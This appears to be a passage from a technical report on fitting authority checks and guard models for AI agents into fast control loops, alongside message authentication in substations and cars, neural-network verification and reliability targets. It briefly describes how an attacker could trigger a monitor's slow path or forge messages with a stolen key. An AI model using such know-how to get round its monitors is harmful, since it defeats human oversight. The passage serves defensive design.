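| Local rules, Agent Governance Toolkit | 99th percentile | under 0.1 ms | under 0.1 | none given | Microsoft |
| Local rules, AgentWall | mean of 14 calls | 0.198 ms | 0.2 | Mac | Aravind |
| Local rules, AgentWall | slowest of 14 calls | 0.745 ms | 0.75 | Mac | Aravind |
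| Classifier and list of known values | per agent run, about two actions | under 10 ms | under 10 | agent benchmark | Sequeira and Iqbal |
| Issuing credentials | estimate | tens of ms | tens | none | Tallam |
| Guard model, StepGuard | mean per call | 599.9 ms | 600 | 4-billion-parameter model, agent benchmark | Zheng and colleagues |
| Language-model judge | mean per call | 1.2 s | 1,200 | two RTX PRO 6000 graphics processors | Sequeira and Iqbal |
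| Robot guardrail, rules alone | mean per task | 0.00 s | under 5 | household simulator | Wang and colleagues |
| Robot guardrail, one fine-tuned model | mean per task | 0.12–0.60 s | 120–600 | household simulator | Wang and colleagues |
| Robot guardrail, repeated language-model calls | mean per task | 7.59–22.81 s | 7,590–22,810 | household simulator | Wang and colleagues |

The label "rule-based" is a poor guide to a guardrail's speed. Wang and colleagues class three of their six guardrails as rule-based. One matches text and states against fixed rules and takes 0.00 seconds after rounding, which could be anything below 5 ms, or five periods of the 1 kHz loop. Another rule-based guardrail is the slowest of the six, at 22.81 seconds, because a language model reasons about every action before the rules apply.

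Even local checks can be too slow for faster loops. A motor's current loop with a period of 62.5 µs would wait more than three periods for AgentWall's average decision. Tallam's slowest average, 15.4 µs, is about a quarter of that period, but the full design intervenes at seven points in each action. Seven evaluations take 108 µs, so the rule evaluation alone would make the loop miss its deadline. The processor with three control tasks in the previous section had room for a check of at most 0.15 ms, which AgentWall's average exceeds.

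### Percentiles and worst cases

A 99th percentile latency excludes the slowest 1% of runs. An agent that acts once a second has one of these slow runs about every 100 seconds, and its user probably won't notice. A 1 kHz loop has about ten of them every second. In that loop, even a delay that affects one run in a million occurs about every 17 minutes.

More testing lowers the rate of late runs that a tester can rule out, but slowly. If each run has the same independent chance p of being late, the probability that n runs include no late one is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, so a tester who sees no late runs can say with 95 percent confidence that p is below about 3/n. Even if none of 20,000 runs were late, the number of runs in Tallam's benchmark, the rate could still be as high as about one in 6,700, or one late run every 7 seconds at 1 kHz. With 14 runs, it could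 be about one in five. To show that a loop is late less than once in 1,000 hours, a tester needs about 3,000 hours without a late run, and the result holds only for the conditions of the test.

Averages can hide long individual delays. Sequeira and Iqbal report that Agent-Sentry adds 0.073 seconds to an average agent run, although one call to the judge takes 1.2 seconds. The average is low because only 3.1 percent of decisions reach the judge. It is the right figure for someone waiting for an agent to finish a task. But at that rate, a control loop that makes 1,000 decisions a second would send 31 of them to the judge every second. About 37 calls would be in progress at any moment, and each command awaiting judgment would reach the actuator more than 1,000 periods late.

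Slow decisions are more common when something unfamiliar happens, because the judge handles the cases in which the faster layers can't distinguish a legitimate new request from a carefully made attack. The judge's share of decisions ranged from 1 percent for a banking agent to 15 percent for a shopping agent. In a control loop, unfamiliar states are often the ones in which timely correction matters most. An attacker who knows the design could also trigger the slow path deliberately, since checks that are late often enough cause the harm the attacker wants.

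Leaving out the judge would not make the checks fast enough for a 1 kHz loop, because the two faster layers still take up to a few milliseconds per action. Those layers alone blocked 96.3 percent of attacks and allowed 93.7 percent of legitimate runs, counting only the runs they could decide. The undecided runs would need a default, and denial is not safe for every plant.

### Where the slow runs come from

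The same check on the same input can take very different times, for reasons that have little to do with its rules.

In many programming languages, a garbage collector periodically frees objects in memory that the program no longer uses. Some collectors pause the program while they work. The length of the pause depends on what else is in memory, so other code can cause a long delay in a simple check. Microsoft offers its toolkit in Python, TypeScript, Rust, Go and .NET, and of these only Rust works without a garbage collector. If a collector paused a 1 kHz loop for 5 ms, the actuator would miss five commands.

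Caches also make check times vary. A processor keeps recently used data in a cache, a small, fast memory, and can read a value from it in about a nanosecond. Fetching a value from main memory takes roughly a hundred times as long. A check that reads 500 scattered values might therefore spend half a microsecond on them if they are all in the cache, or 50 microseconds if none are. Benchmarks tend to show the lower figure because they repeat the same check thousands of times and the data stay in the cache. On a control computer, other tasks run between checks and push those data out.

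Some published timings vary in ways the papers don't explain. AgentWall's slowest decision was its first, which allowed the agent to read a file in its own workspace and took 0.745 ms. Later in the same test, allowing it to write a file there took 0.139 ms. In Tallam's results, decisions took 11.0 µs on average for a delegation chain of one and 4.9 µs for a chain of four, although longer chains should take longer. Start-up costs seem the most likely cause in both cases. Whatever the cause, the times differed by a factor of two to five under test conditions with about as little interference as a designer could hope for.

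The time a check takes also depends on what else the computer is doing. An ordinary operating system may suspend a check halfway through to run another program. A real-time operating system can prevent this by giving the check a high priority, but this delays lower-priority tasks, and response-time analysis has to include that delay. A busy program on another core can still slow the check, because the cores of a modern processor share memory and often part of the cache. Guard models also take longer to respond when many requests have to queue for the same graphics processor.

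A network adds further delay. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond, so a round trip to a server 100 km away takes a full period of the 1 kHz loop, not counting the server's computing time. Queues in switches add a delay that varies with other traffic, and lost messages have to be resent. Tallam accepts that network delay matters even for office agents, and requires the policy engine to run alongside the agent so that the seven points don't each need a round trip.

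Engineers can remove much of this variation by reserving all memory before the loop starts, putting a fixed limit on the number of rules, keeping the code in memory with a constant access time and giving the check its own core. A check that compares a few numbers with stored limits would work well under these constraints. A general policy engine would need a rewrite, and the published timings would then no longer apply to it.

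### A substation that authenticates every measurement

Fast machines do use some authority checks, and electrical substations are an example of what it takes to fit one within a deadline. When a power line short-circuits, a protective relay has to detect the fault and open a circuit breaker. In older substations, copper wires carry the measurements to the relay. In digital ones, a merging unit converts currents and voltages into numbers and broadcasts them over Ethernet to several relays at once. Protection has a hard deadline and a steady stream of fresh data, though it is not strictly a control loop because the relay acts only when it detects a fault. Attackers can disrupt protection with false measurements.

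*A Lightweight and Post-Quantum Secure Framework for IEC 61869-9 Sampled Value Communication* (Hussain, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes how IEC 62351-6, the standard for securing these messages, changed. The 2007 version recommended RSA digital signatures, in which the sender signs each message with a private key that only it holds, and any receiver can verify the signature with a matching public key. Performance studies then found that one verification took several milliseconds. Protection messages have a limit of 3 ms, and at a common rate of 4,000 measurements a second, a new measurement arrives every 0.25 ms. Even at 2 ms per verification, a relay would need eight seconds of processor time for every second of data, so it could not keep up.

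The 2020 edition moved to message authentication codes and names two methods, HMAC-SHA256 and AES-GMAC. The sender uses a secret key it shares with the receivers to compute a short tag for each message. Each receiver recomputes the tag and discards the message if the two tags differ. Computing a tag takes far less arithmetic than an RSA signature, so it suits the small processors in such devices.

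Even these can be a strain at the higher data rates. The table shows four of the eight profiles in IEC 61869-9, the standard for the measurement streams.

| Samples per second | Samples per message | Time between messages |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1 | 250 µs |
| 4,800 | 2 | 417 µs |
| 12,800 | 8 | 625 µs |
| 96,000 | 1 | 10.4 µs |

At the highest rate, the receiver has 10.4 µs to read a message, check it and pass it on. Tallam's rule evaluation, which seems instantaneous compared with an office agent, would take most or all of that time. Packing several samples into one message leaves more time for each check but delays the samples. With eight samples per message at 12,800 samples a second, the oldest waits about 0.55 ms before it leaves the merging unit. Relays often receive several streams. With six streams of 4,000 messages a second each, a relay has about 42 µs per message for all of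 its work.

Hussain and colleagues tried to make the check faster. They built a sender and a receiver in C and compared several codes across all eight profiles. An optimised version of Chaskey-12, a lightweight code, took about 90 percent less time than HMAC. They also shortened the input. Only a counter and the measurements change from one message to the next, so the tag covers just those, and the receiver compares the remaining fields with stored values. This shortcut appears to need a separate key for each stream. If two streams shared a key, an attacker could copy a message from one, relabel it as the other, and pass both the tag check and the field comparison.

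The slow part of the check happens before any measurements flow, when a key server authenticates each device and gives it the group's key. Public-key cryptography is acceptable at this stage because no breaker is waiting for the result. Hussain and colleagues replace it with a newer method designed to resist quantum computers and leave the check on each message unchanged. In governance terms, the key server authorizes each device once. After that, a valid tag shows only that somebody with the key produced the message and that nobody altered it on the way.

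### What the shared key gives up

An RSA signature identifies one sender, because only that sender has the private key. With a group key, every relay that can check a tag can also produce one, so the relays have to trust each other as well as the merging unit. An attacker who takes over a single relay can send false measurements in the merging unit's name, and the other relays will accept them.

A separate key for each pair of devices would fix this, but the merging unit would then have to compute a separate tag for every receiver. With ten receivers, it would compute ten tags per message and lose some of the time saved by not using RSA.

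The shared key also weakens the evidence available after an accident. An investigator can't use a tag to prove which device sent a message, as they could with a signature, because the device that stored the message also holds the key and could have forged it. This matters for AI governance because schemes like Tallam's are meant to establish afterwards who did what under whose authority. A loop that authenticates with shared keys needs other evidence, such as logs that each device signs later, when there is time.

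Authentication doesn't guarantee that a measurement is true. Hussain and colleagues cite experiments in which coordinated false data that obeyed the physics of the grid escaped detection. The experimenters recommended comparing the stream with independent, trusted measurements. Failed checks can also cause problems. Discarding one bad message matters little when the next arrives a quarter of a millisecond later, but if an operator distributes the wrong key, the relay discards every message and can no longer monitor the line it protects.

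### Shortened codes on vehicle networks

Car designers face the same choice with much less room in each message. Many of a car's control units communicate over a Controller Area Network (CAN), a shared cable on which every unit receives every message. A classic CAN message carries at most eight bytes of data and no sender's address. Its identifier describes the content, such as a wheel speed, so any unit on the cable can send a message that looks as if it came from the brakes.

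A full HMAC-SHA256 tag is 32 bytes long and would fill four eight-byte messages, so car makers send only part of the tag. One profile in the industry's AUTOSAR standard uses 24 bits of the tag and 8 bits of a counter, which together take up half of a message. The counter lets the receiver reject messages that an attacker has recorded and replayed.

At 500,000 bits a second, a message with four bytes of data takes up to 190 µs, including the extra bits that CAN inserts to keep units synchronised. Adding the four bytes of code and counter raises this to 270 µs. The extra 80 µs is easy to accept for one brake message every 10 ms, but all units share the cable. If four-byte messages keep it busy half of the time, protecting all of them raises the load to 71 percent, and low-priority messages wait longer. A message that already uses all eight bytes needs a second message for its code. The units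 at both ends also need time to compute the code. How much time depends on the chip and whether it has dedicated circuits for this.

Shortening the code makes it easier to guess. A random guess at a 24-bit code is right once in 16.8 million attempts, so an attacker who sent a thousand forged messages a second would succeed about every 4.7 hours on average. That would be far too weak for bank transfers if the attacker could keep trying unnoticed. In a car, the receiver would reject millions of forged messages before accepting one and could raise an alarm, and one false message might do little before the next genuine one replaced it. Whether a 24-bit code is good enough depends on what a single accepted message can do. Newer versions of CAN carry up to 64 bytes per message, leaving space for longer codes.

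As in the substation, the units share secret keys, so a compromised unit can pose as any other unit whose key it holds. A valid code also doesn't show that a command is sensible. If an attacker takes over the brake controller itself, its commands will carry valid codes.

### One local check or a chain

An engineer can find an upper bound on the time a given chip needs for the checks that fit in substations and cars, because the input has a known maximum length, the device already holds the key, and the answer doesn't depend on another machine. With agent governance, the number of steps depends on the action, and some steps wait for a credential service, a language model or a person. Suppose an action needs a rule evaluation that takes 15 µs, a credential that takes 20 ms to issue, and a guard model call that takes 600 ms. Together these steps take about 620 ms, and reducing the rule evaluation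 time to zero would shorten the total by about one part in 40,000.

Faster hardware will narrow this gap, but StepGuard would have to run 6,000 times as fast as it did in the benchmark to use no more than a tenth of a 1 kHz loop's period. It would also need a guaranteed maximum run time, which none of the guard models in the table has. A loop with slower dynamics, such as a route planner that updates every few seconds, can wait 600 ms for a guard model.

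Not every rule has to delay the command. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) sorts an agent's constraints by when the system must enforce them. Hard limits apply before or during the action, and softer ones can apply after it is partly or fully complete. Where a person must decide, the time allowed depends on how long the action stays reversible. For a fast control loop, this leaves little to check on each cycle beyond whether the command comes from a holder of the right key and is within limits that somebody approved earlier. Deciding who gets the key and what the limits are can take weeks, as long as it happens before the machine starts.

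## Formal proof: control software and learned controllers

A formal proof shows by logic that a program has a property for every input it could receive. Engineers complete the proof before the machine starts, so it adds no time to the control loop. If they can prove that a controller never commands a current above 20 amperes, the loop doesn't need to check that limit every cycle. Proofs can replace such checks on a command's content, but they can't establish who sent a particular message, because that depends on events after the machine has started. At most, engineers can prove that the software rejects every message without a valid authentication code.

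Testing rarely covers every input. Two 16-bit sensor readings have about 4.3 billion combinations, which a computer running a million tests a second could cover in 72 minutes. Five 32-bit readings have about 10⁴⁸ combinations, and most controllers also carry over values from earlier cycles, which adds more cases to test. Proof methods avoid this by reasoning about whole ranges of inputs at once.

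### Four things to prove about a brake

| Subject | Example of a claim | What the engineers assume |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The controller never divides by zero or overflows a variable | Ranges of the sensor readings, a correct compiler |
| Timing | Each run finishes within 0.3 ms | A model of the processor |
| Operating system | No other program can change the controller's memory | Hardware that works as documented |
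| Closed loop | Slip never stays above 0.2 for more than 50 ms | A model of the wheel, tyre and road |

Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. Code that never divides by zero can still lock the wheel, and a control law that prevents locking in the mathematical model fails if its commands arrive late. Only the closed-loop claim is about the car's behaviour, and it holds for the real car only if the software carries out the control law correctly and on time.

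### Bounding a variable

Engineers can prove claims about code with abstract interpretation, a method that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977. An analyser works through the program without running it and tracks a range of possible values for each variable.

Suppose a controller smooths a sensor reading s, which lies between −10 and 10. It starts with x = 0 and computes x = 0.5x + s in every cycle. A later line divides by x − 50, so the program fails if x ever equals 50.

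1. After one cycle, x lies between −10 and 10. After two cycles the range is −15 to 15, and after three it is −17.5 to 17.5.
2. The range approaches −20 to 20 but never quite gets there, so an analyser that followed every cycle would never finish. It therefore jumps ahead to a preset threshold, a step called widening. With thresholds at 10, 100 and 1,000, it jumps from 15 to 100.
3. The analyser tests the guess. If x starts a cycle between −100 and 100, it ends the cycle between −60 and 60, which is inside the guessed range. So x can never leave that range, however long the program runs.
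4. The range still includes 50, so the analyser would warn of a possible division by zero. This is a false alarm, because x never exceeds 20. Running the range through the loop again narrows it to ±60, and once more to ±40. The alarm disappears, and the division needs no check at run time.

The guess may be too wide, but it never leaves out a value that x can take. Astrée, an analyser for control software written in C, works on this principle. It finds every run-time error of the types it covers but may also report errors that cannot happen, as *Field-Sensitive Value Analysis of Embedded C Programs with Union Types* explains.

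The method is practical only if it raises few false alarms. Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues (2003), in *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software*, estimated that if 5 percent of the checks in a program of a few hundred thousand lines raised false alarms, engineers would need several person-years to dismiss them by hand. The main program they analysed had 132,000 lines of C and about 10,000 variables that persist between cycles, and an earlier version of the analyser raised 1,200 false alarms on it. To improve the analyser, they used a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could presume that every alarm was false and look for its cause. Often the analyser had failed to track a relation between variables, for example that two of them always stay close together. After they extended it to track such relations, 11 alarms remained, and 3 for some versions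 of the program. The analysis took 1 hour and 40 minutes on an ordinary PC.

Further refinement removed the remaining alarms for a family of Airbus control programs of up to a million lines, according to *Static Analysis of Run-Time Errors in Embedded Real-Time Parallel C Programs* (2012). *The parallel implementation of the Astrée static analyzer* reports analysis times for two fly-by-wire programs, which turn a pilot's inputs into commands for the control surfaces. The analysis took 1 hour for a 70,000-line program and 10.5 hours for a 380,000-line program with a much more complex design, with no false alarms in either.

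These programs suit the method unusually well because design tools generate most of the code from block diagrams, and the code never allocates memory while running, never uses recursion and hardly uses pointers. A typical policy engine handles text of any length and allocates memory while running, so these results don't apply to it. A limit check written in the same restricted style as the flight-control code would be much easier to analyse.

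A program without run-time errors can still compute the wrong command. If a programmer wrote a plus sign instead of a minus sign, so that the controller pushed the aircraft away from its intended attitude, Astrée might report nothing. Blanchet and colleagues also had to supply the ranges of the sensor inputs, and they left execution time to a separate analysis.

### Bounding execution time

Static timing analysis produces the worst-case execution time used in the scheduling calculations. One established tool, aiT, also builds on abstract interpretation, as *Probabilistic Interval Analysis of Unreliable Programs* (2024) notes. The analysis works on the compiled machine code, because that is what the processor runs. It finds every path through the code, bounds the number of times each loop can repeat, works out the longest time for each stretch of instructions and adds up the times along the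 slowest path.

For example, a piece of code might need 50 clock cycles to start and 30 to finish, with a loop in between that runs at most eight times. Each pass through the loop takes 20 or 35 cycles, depending on a branch. The slowest path then takes 50 + 8 × 35 + 30 = 360 cycles, or 3.6 µs on a 100 MHz processor.

Memory complicates this. Suppose each pass also reads the same stored limit, and a read adds 40 cycles if the value isn't in the cache. An analysis that doesn't model the cache has to add 40 cycles to all eight passes, for a total of 680. But the first read brings the value into the cache, and if the analysis can show that nothing in the loop pushes it out, only the first pass is slow and the bound drops to 400 cycles. On some processors, a cache hit can make the whole run slower by changing the order of later instructions, so the analysis has to cover both cases.

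Multicore processors make the bounds much larger. Suppose four cores take turns using one connection to main memory. A read may have to wait for three others and take 160 cycles instead of 40. If the cores also share the cache, a program on another core can push the stored limit out between any two passes, so the analysis must count all eight reads as slow. The bound becomes 50 + 8 × 195 + 30 = 1,640 cycles, about four times what it was, although most runs may take no longer than before.

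Shared memory also affects where a governance check can go, because the memory traffic of a policy engine on one core can raise the worst-case execution time of every control task on another. Designers can limit this effect by giving each core its own part of the cache and fixed time slots for memory access, or remove it by leaving the other cores off.

Learned controllers are fairly easy to time. A neural network of fixed size does the same multiplications in the same order for every input. With 13,000 parameters and ten cycles for each multiplication, it needs about 1.3 ms at 100 MHz. That is too slow for a motor's current loop but fast enough for robot navigation. A guard model's run time has no fixed limit unless the designer caps the length of its answer.

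### A kernel that enforces permissions

A proof about a controller's code is of little use if another program can overwrite the controller's memory. If the controller shares a computer with an AI planner, the kernel (the part of the operating system with full control of the hardware) has to prevent this. seL4 is a small kernel with about 8,700 lines of C and some assembly code. In 2009, a team at the Australian research organisation NICTA completed a proof that seL4's C code meets its formal specification. A proof-checking program verified every step of the proof, which was about 200,000 lines long.

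Later proofs showed that, under the specification, one program can neither read nor change another's data without permission. For some processors, researchers also extended the proof from the C code to the compiled machine code, so users no longer have to trust the compiler.

seL4 grants permissions through capabilities. A capability is a record, kept by the kernel, that allows a program to do certain things with a certain object, such as write to one region of memory. When a program asks the kernel for an operation, the kernel looks up the capability. This is an authority check, and a quick one, because the answer is already in the computer's memory.

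Control loops can avoid even that lookup. At start-up, the kernel can give the controller sole access to the memory addresses that drive the motor, and give the planner access only to a location for new targets. The processor's memory hardware then blocks the planner from commanding the motor directly, and the controller sends its commands without calling the kernel. This arrangement checks only which program is acting, so it can't detect when a permitted target is part of a harmful plan. Tallam's reasoning plane is meant to detect that.

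The seL4 proof also assumes that the hardware behaves as its manual describes and that the start-up code and assembly code are correct. Devices that write directly to memory can bypass the kernel's protection, so they must be restricted separately. The original proof covers what the kernel does on a single core but not how long it takes, so a hard real-time system also needs a timing analysis of the kernel.

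### Two neurons

Conventional control code has a structure that engineers designed, and an analyser can exploit it. A trained network is mostly a long list of numbers. Many networks use the ReLU function, which passes positive numbers on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Two such neurons are enough to show why proofs about networks are difficult:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the task is to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. Interval propagation, the range-tracking used in the smoothing example, gives a range of −1 to 1 for x₁ − x₂, so the first neuron's output lies between 0 and 1. The second neuron's output has the same range. Adding the two outputs' upper bounds gives an upper bound of 2 for y, which is too loose for the proof.

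The true maximum is 1. The bound of 2 would require both neurons to reach 1 at once, but whenever one is positive the other is zero. Splitting the problem into two cases gives this maximum. If x₁ is at least x₂, then y = x₁ − x₂, and otherwise y = x₂ − x₁. Both are at most 1.

Every ReLU neuron has two cases, so n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ combinations. With 300 neurons that is about 10⁹⁰. Most real problems require checking far fewer. If x₁ lies between 0.6 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 0.4, the first neuron is always positive and the second always zero, so neither has to be split into cases. But nobody knows in advance how many splits a proof will need, and a slightly larger range of inputs can require many times more.

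Better bounds reduce the need for splitting. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never exceeds (z + 1)/2. Applying this straight-line bound to both neurons gives

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel, which gives the exact answer without splitting. In deeper networks, the straight lines leave gaps that grow with each layer, so modern tools bound the whole problem first and split only where the bound is too loose.

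### From Reluplex to the 2026 competition

Guy Katz and four colleagues published the solver Reluplex in 2017. It adapted the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear constraints, to put off splitting a ReLU until necessary. They tested it on ACAS Xu, a drone collision-avoidance system made up of 45 networks with 300 neurons each. A network's five inputs describe the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft, and its five outputs score the possible advice, such as a strong left turn. One property is that the network must not advise that the way is clear when another aircraft is close ahead and approaching. Proving or refuting such properties took from seconds to days, and some attempts never finished.

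The same problems are now routine. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the 116-second limit for each. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, typically needed one to three seconds for a proof, and 12.9 seconds for one of the harder ones. It ran on a modern graphics processor, so not all of the improvement comes from better algorithms. The property holds in 139 of the problems. For each of the other 47, the tools found an input that violates it, which is more useful to a designer than a failed proof.

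Across the competition's main track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94 percent. The rate varies greatly with the type of network.

| Network | Parameters | Average time limit | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller with stability certificate | 275 | about 27 s | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for simple control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | about 90 s | 6 | 6 | 0 |
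| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Image classifier, VGGNet-16 | 138 million | 1,200 s | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Image classifier, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Image classifiers trained for provable stability | not given | 360 s | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Image classifiers, vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.7 million | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |

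The table shows α,β-CROWN's results. The networks closest to control loops are small, and the tool solved every problem about them. Size alone doesn't determine whether the tool succeeds, since VGGNet-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers and the tool solved all 18 of its problems. Some of these allowed only one pixel to change, which leaves few neurons undecided. The set of transformer problems, by contrast, excludes any that a simple method could prove.

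### Trusting the prover

Verification tools are large programs and have faults too. NeuralSAT finished fourth although the judges marked 94 of its answers as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such answer. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200 vision-transformer properties, 77 more than the winner. This may be a real advance, but the organisers had removed nearly all the transformer problems with known counterexamples, so false proofs would probably have gone undetected. The judges marked 10 of ACT's answers wrong elsewhere in the competition.

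Rounding can also make the result ambiguous. α,β-CROWN proved 34 of 50 properties of an adaptive cruise control, and the tool Vibecheck refuted 17 of the same 50, so at least one property was both proved and refuted. Under the rules, a counterexample that misses the required output by no more than 0.0001 earns full points but doesn't count against a tool that proved the property. This close to the limit, the answer depends on how the computer rounds numbers. An engineer can deal with this by proving a slightly stricter limit than the machine needs.

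Vibecheck came second overall, solving 3,108 problems with no answers marked wrong. Its developers had the AI coding agent Claude Code write it over two months. For a safety case, a good competition record is weaker evidence than a proof checkable by a second, much simpler program. Ladner and colleagues say that requiring such proofs is a longer-term goal for the competition.

### Adding the plant

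Most of these proofs cover one pass through a network, but a control loop runs the network thousands of times, and each command changes the next input. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) treats verifying the whole loop as a separate problem, in which the specification concerns the states of a plant model instead of the network's output.

Reachability analysis extends range-tracking to the whole control loop. It starts with a range of possible plant states, bounds the network's commands for that range, calculates which states the plant could reach by the next cycle, and repeats. The property holds if none of the computed ranges contains an unsafe state.

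The ranges can grow quickly even when the real deviation shrinks. Suppose a controller for the unstable plant x′ = 5x + u, from the theory of delay, computes u = −10x every 20 ms and acts at once. Over one period, the plant's own growth multiplies the deviation by 1.105, and the command subtracts 0.210 times the original deviation, leaving 0.895 times the original. After one second, the deviation is 0.4 percent of its original size. But if the analysis tracks x and u as separate ranges, it ignores that the command always opposes the deviation. It must include commands that push the wrong way, so the range grows by a factor of 1.315 each period. After one second, the range is about 900,000 times its original width, and the analysis can't rule out a crash even though none will happen.

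This is the two-neuron problem repeated 50 times. The remedy is similarly to keep each command's bound as a formula in the state and to split the starting range where necessary. Both steps require more computation as the plant gains state variables.

*Closing the Loop* (2026) presents a tool of this type called CLIPPER and tests it on the 12 problems from the 2025 round of ARCH-COMP, a competition for closed-loop verification. The problems cover nine systems in which a network controls a plant that must reach a target while avoiding unsafe states. CLIPPER solved an airplane problem with 12 state variables and an attitude-control problem with 6, which are among the largest in the set. CORA, an established tool, could not decide either of them. A third tool, immrax, solved both but took four to six times as long as CLIPPER. CORA was faster than CLIPPER on the smaller vehicle-navigation problems.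 A few of the specifications turned out to be false.

These results apply in discrete time, so they cover the plant's state at each control step but not between steps. A wheel could in principle exceed its slip limit and recover between two samples. A shorter control period reduces this concern but adds more steps to analyse for each second of motion.

A simple model of an aircraft's position, attitude and speeds needs only twelve state variables. A humanoid robot with 29 joints has at least 58, one angle and one speed for each joint, and its feet make and break contact with the ground. The proof for the competition's drone controller avoids long chains of steps by using a Lyapunov function, a formula whose value must fall as the drone moves. If the value falls everywhere in a region except at the target, the drone settles at the target, and a single-step proof covers all later steps. (Barrier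 functions use a similar idea to keep a plant out of unsafe states.) However, the drone in that problem was two-dimensional, and another small network modeled its physics.

### Plant models and camera images

A closed-loop proof applies only to the model of the plant, which is never exact. For the unstable plant above, engineers can prove the property for a range of growth rates, say 4 to 7 per second, instead of exactly 5. This result is more useful but harder to prove, and it still doesn't cover a rate of 11. Someone has to justify the range with measurements.

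Stating the property can be harder than proving it. "Slip stays below 0.2" compares two numbers. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) points out that safety requirements concern objects, distances and events over time, but a camera delivers only pixels. Nobody can write down which combinations of pixels show a pedestrian, so "the car brakes for pedestrians" can't be stated as a simple numerical comparison.

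Researchers usually prove a narrower property, that no small change to a given image alters the network's answer. For the vision transformers in the competition, each colour value could change by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. Each proof covers only one image and its near-copies, and fog, glare or a different viewing angle changes an image by much more. The two transformers classify only about 60 percent of ordinary test images correctly, and proving that their answers are stable does not make them more accurate.

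Provable stability can also come with lower accuracy. One network trained for it classifies 83.5 percent of small photographs correctly, and for 66.0 percent the answer is both correct and provably stable against changes of 2/255. For a network of the same design trained for changes of 8/255, the corresponding figures are 57.2 and 35.5 percent.

Replacing the camera with a second network that generates images partly avoids the problem. The competition included a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. Its designers connected an image generator to the controller, so the combined network's inputs were the aircraft's offset from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers for variations in the scene. Properties can then be stated numerically, and nine tools solved all 60 problems. The result covers every image the generator can produce, but nobody has proved that these include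 every image a real camera might capture on a taxiway.

### What remains out of reach

In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues reported the view of researchers at a seminar that complete verification of realistic learning-enabled pipelines remains out of reach. These pipelines run from cameras through large pretrained models to planning and control. The difficulties with specifying images support this view, as does the gap between 12 state variables and a humanoid's 58 or more.

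The same paper also cites contrary evidence for individual parts. It states that existing methods can handle realistic networks of the size found in control and perception, and gives the example of an emergency braking controller, trained by trial and error, that researchers verified together with a model of the car. The competition results support this claim for control networks, but much less clearly for perception. For a small learned controller with a handful of measured inputs and a well-understood plant, complete verification of the model is often possible today. For everything upstream of such a controller, Zheng and colleagues recommend proving what can be proved about the interfaces between components and adding a monitor with a verified fallback controller, known as the Simplex architecture.

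A proof covers only one set of weights, so a retrained network needs new proofs. At the speeds in the 2026 competition, repeating all 186 ACAS Xu proofs takes minutes, or six hours if every problem runs to its time limit. A company could therefore require a full set of proofs before any new version goes into a machine. The machine would also need to check that it has received the version the proofs cover. It can do this by verifying a digital signature on the file at startup, before the control loop has any deadlines to meet.

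## Redundancy: reliability calculations and experiments on independent failure

A processor can overheat or a connector can work loose even when the control software has been proved correct. Designers deal with such faults through redundancy, building several channels that do the same job, each with its own computer and often its own sensors, so that the machine keeps working when one fails. How well this works depends mostly on how often the channels fail together.

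### One failure in a billion hours

The US Federal Aviation Administration requires catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to be "extremely improbable". *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024) defines such a failure as one that nobody expects during the total operational life of all aircraft of a type. Engineers take this to mean at most one failure in a billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. A rough calculation shows why. A fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulates about ten million hours. If 100 different faults could each cause a catastrophe, a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour for each fault limits the expected total to about one accident in the life of the fleet.

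Testing can't demonstrate a failure rate as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour. By the 3/n rule used earlier for late runs of an authority check, 95 percent confidence in that rate takes 3 billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years on one unit, or 3,400 years with a hundred units running at once.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made this argument at NASA and looked for ways around it. They considered the reliability growth model, which extrapolates the falling failure rate as testers find and remove bugs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 with one bug removed to 0.0008 with six removed. A flight control program that handles ten inputs a second must have a chance of failure per input of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ to keep the chance of failure during a ten-hour flight below 10⁻⁹. If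 the first program's trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach that level, and waiting for the last one to appear would take 340,000 years (the match with the earlier figure is a coincidence). For the five other programs, the wait ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

Faster computers have weakened part of this argument. A thousand computers that each simulate flight a hundred times faster than real time could cover 3 billion hours in about three and a half years. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that very long simulated tests have become feasible, but point out that the doubt is then about the test equipment and the program that checks each output. If the simulator models ice on a runway wrongly, every simulated landing on ice will repeat the mistake.

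Littlewood and Strigini also treat careful development and proof as evidence that a program has no faults, which is different from evidence for a particular failure rate. Suppose engineers are 99 percent sure that a program is perfect, and think that if it isn't, it would fail once in 10,000 hours. Their estimate of the probability of failure in the first hour is then one in a million, a thousand times the target of 10⁻⁹. To reach the target this way, they would need to be 99.999 percent sure that the program is perfect.

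### Two out of three

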